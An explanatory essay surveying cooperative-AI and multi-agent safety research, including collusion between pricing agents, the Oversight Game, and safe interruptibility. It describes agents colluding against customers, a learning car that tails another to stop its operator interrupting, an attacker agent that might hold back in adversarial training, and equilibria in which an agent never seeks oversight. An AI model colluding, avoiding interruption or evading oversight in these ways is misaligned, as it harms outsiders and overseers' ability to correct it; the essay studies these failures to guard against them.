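*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made cooperation an explicit agenda for AI research. It called for research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. In particular, it called for progress in understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. It also called for more work on mixed motives, where the parties' interests partly conflict, because much research had studied teams with a single goal.

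Hammond and colleagues later sorted the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways that people outside the group don't want.

They demonstrated miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones. The first learned to move right for emergency vehicles, and the second learned to move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without this training. A guaranteed minimum payoff is little help here, since both drivers share the goal of letting the ambulance through and only need to choose the same side.

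Their definition of conflict includes two ARCTIC agents that never start cooperating. By the same reasoning, two shops that both charge the low price are missing an outcome that is better for both. Whether that is a failure depends on how it affects the customers, who don't appear in the table of profits. A learning method that uses only this table can't distinguish a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people want cooperation from one in which they don't.

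The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a survey of measures people use against collusion and how each might apply to AI agents. The measures include penalties, rewards for whistleblowers, audits and changes to market rules. The problems the survey leaves open include how to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and how to know whom to penalize when agents can change identity.

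Testing agents one at a time won't reveal collusion either, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Some safety methods also depend on agents not cooperating. Training an attacker against a defender, as Jaques described, would protect nobody if the attacker learned to hold back.

### From games to properties of agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes moving away from experiments with classic games. Behaviour in simple games may not predict behaviour in complex settings, and language models have probably seen the Prisoner's Dilemma in training. Their choices can also change when the problem is worded differently or when they recognize a test. A model may also cooperate only because it isn't yet good at pursuing its own goals, which would make its cooperation a poor guide to what a more capable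 model will do.

The alternative is to measure properties of agents and how each affects the results when agents interact. The Foundation lists 27 properties, in groups covering motives, understanding of others, communication, norms and strategy. They include altruism, spite, keeping commitments, deception, coerciveness and willingness to punish others for breaking norms. Another is exploitability, which here means how easily other agents can exploit the agent, rather than its distance from a Nash equilibrium. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the proposal, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

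The Foundation doesn't claim that any property on the list is desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. Being hard to exploit, for example, protects a customer's agent from a dishonest seller, but it also helps a cartel keep its members in line.

### Skills that also serve coercion

Many of the skills that Dafoe and colleagues wanted to improve can serve coercion as well as cooperation. An agent that understands its partner's aims can find a good compromise or the partner's weak points. An agent that can commit to promises can also commit to threats. Manipulator's threats, for example, can support both fair and unfair offers.

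Designers also can't simply leave out coercive skills, because an agent that can't punish has no way to deter a bully. Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment is often essential to cooperation, as when a contract lets each side accept a penalty for breaking it.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. Their first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. The claim about outsiders is empirical and isn't always true. They themselves mention online reputation systems that help criminals cooperate, and in the example of the two shops, the harm to customers is one and a half times the shops' gain.

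The second argument is that improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard stay evenly matched, whereas improvements in cooperative skill add up. But coercive gains cancel out only if both sides improve together, and in Piche and colleagues' attack on GPT-OSS-120B, only the attacker was learning. Dafoe and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument works best when coercion merely transfers wealth. When coercion is destructive, they rely on deterrence, and point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been more careful, so the weapons haven't led to more destruction.

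Their third argument is that cells formed larger organisms and tribes formed cities and states, which suggests that broad cooperation tends to outcompete narrow or parasitic groups. But a large group can win by conquering its neighbours, so its success doesn't show that everyone affected was better off.

A more practical reply is to first develop the skills that favour cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues suggest trusted mediators, agreements that bind all sides, and communication that the listener is free to ignore. These are safer for the parties, but not necessarily for anyone else, since an agreement that binds all sides can be an agreement to fix prices. If both shops delegated their prices to McAleer and colleagues' mediator, the mediator would raise prices from £6 to £8 because this benefits both shops. Being free to ignore messages also does little to protect an agent that believes false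 ones, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

The Foundation calls this approach differential technology development and compares it to introducing seat belts before fast cars. It admits that nobody has a clear account of what this would mean for cooperative AI. In practice, researchers consider the risks each time they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and the Foundation advises them to consult colleagues who work on safety.

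### Keeping options open for several principals

Some methods aim to protect people more directly, by ensuring that they can still correct an agent after they start using it. One of these, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. This discourages it from doing permanent damage, even if nobody has listed the kinds of damage to avoid. Supporters call such an agent conservative, meaning that it has little effect on its surroundings, not that its payoff stays close to a guaranteed baseline.

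The same penalty may help when an agent serves several principals. Suppose two people share a robot that can permanently turn a machine into a tea maker or a coffee maker, and the machine will last ten days. If the robot maximizes a weighted average of their interests and the tea drinker has slightly more weight, it will choose tea at once. But if the two are still negotiating and are equally likely to settle on either drink tomorrow, choosing today gives them the drink they settle on for an average of five days out of ten, while waiting until tomorrow gives it to them for nine.

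A robot with a large enough penalty would wait, because choosing either drink would leave it unable to make the other. It wouldn't need a model of the negotiations to do this, but if its principals never reach a decision, it may wait until the machine wears out.

Preserving an ability also doesn't help the principals if the robot won't let them redirect it. If there are several robots, one that could still make tea might stop another from making it. And the penalty has little effect on harm that the agent can easily stop causing. A shop that charges £8 today can charge £6 tomorrow, so colluding with its rival doesn't reduce its options. The extension to several principals is still preliminary, especially for more than two.

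### Interrupting agents that learn from each other

An operator can also protect people by interrupting an agent, for example by taking the wheel of a self-driving car. But a learning agent may discover how to avoid interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can happen even if nobody interrupts the agent itself.

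In their example, Adam's car drives in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car earns rewards for arriving quickly and loses a little for driving too close. It learns that following closely stops Adam from braking, so it stays close. If the road is then snowy, Adam can't slow down safely, even with working brakes, because Bob's car is too close.

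El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy is to keep interruptions from affecting what the agents learn. Their definition of dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions:

- The agents still try every action in every situation infinitely often, even as the chance that they respond to an interruption approaches 100%.
- Given an agent's current estimates, its situation and its action, the way it updates those estimates doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are.

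Agents that can see each other's actions meet the second condition if they use a suitable learning rule such as Q-learning. They learn a separate value for each combination of actions, so it doesn't matter whether another agent chose its action freely. Agents that see only their own actions don't meet this condition.

To prove this, El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose action 0 or 1, earning 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Suppose the second agent prefers action 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time. The first agent then succeeds 10% of the time when it plays 0. If an operator forces the second agent to play 1 in 90% of rounds, that rate falls to 1%. The first agent can't observe the operator's intervention, so it underestimates the value of action 0.

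The solution is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to have them all ignore that round. In the remaining rounds, action 0 again succeeds 10% of the time. This works only if the operator decides whether to interrupt before seeing the result. If the operator labelled every crash as an interruption, the agents would ignore all the crashes and learn that crashes never happen.

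The first condition can require many random actions. In one of the schedules that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient, an agent's chance of acting at random is a constant divided by the m-th root of the number of visits to a situation, where m is the number of agents. If the constant is 1, after 10,000 visits each agent would still act at random 1% of the time with two agents, and about 40% of the time with ten. The schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, so less randomness should be enough in practice, but random actions on a real road are still a risk.

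The proofs assume a limited number of situations, which the agents can fully observe, and estimates stored in a table instead of a neural network. Interruptions can still influence which of several equilibria the agents reach, because they change how often the agents visit each situation.

More fundamentally, the method preserves whatever the agents would have learned without interruptions, good or bad. If a regulator interrupted the two shops and imposed the low price for a week, agents that met the definition would learn nothing from it and could go straight back to charging £8.

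### An agent that asks for oversight

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives the agent a reason to involve people. It starts with an agent whose behaviour is already fixed and adds a second layer that decides when to consult a human. At each step, this layer either lets the agent act or asks for oversight, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead.

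The main theorem is that if switching from asking the human to acting alone in one situation doesn't reduce the agent's expected payoff, it doesn't reduce the human's either. The theorem assumes that the game is a potential game, with a shared function Φ, and that the human doesn't benefit from being asked more often except through the effect on Φ.

The proof is short. When the agent switches, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ, so Φ can't have fallen. The human's payoff changes by the same amount, plus a second part that can't be negative under the other assumption.

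The theorem therefore depends mostly on its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem true automatically. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as requirements for the designer, who sets penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. They don't claim that agents and people naturally share interests.

In one experiment, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing carry penalties of 0.1 each. In a single step, oversight is worth its combined penalty of 0.2 if it prevents an unsafe action that had more than a 0.4% chance of happening. Overman and Bayati prove that if the players can avoid unsafe actions completely, some pair of policies does so with the lowest possible oversight penalty. Neither player can then reduce this penalty alone without making unsafe actions possible.

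But there is also a bad equilibrium, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees, even when disaster is certain. If the agent alone starts asking, its payoff falls by 0.1 and nothing else changes, because the human still trusts it. If the human alone starts overseeing, the result is the same. Neither can do better by changing alone, so even if learning is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, it may not reach a safe one.

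Small differences between the players' rewards matter too. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's return by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and κ = 0.1, that is 40, almost as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

Both experiments ended in safe behaviour. In the first, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers added lava. The human could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so they replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. After about 2,500 rounds of training, the agent no longer entered the lava, and the players used oversight in about 28% of steps.

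The second experiment used 144 tasks in which a tool-using assistant receives incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a first trade without saying how much to trade. One language model decided when to ask for oversight, and another played the human. On average over ten training runs, the first model asked for oversight in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the second chose to oversee in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but a real person may be slower, less consistent or unable to recognize the danger. Overman and Bayati say tests with people are still necessary.

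Their method is for agents that might cause harm through mistakes or too little supervision, not for agents that deliberately evade control. It also protects only against actions the designer has listed as unsafe. If each shop's owner oversees its pricing agent and collusion isn't listed, the agents have no reason to ask before charging £8, and the owners have no reason to stop them.
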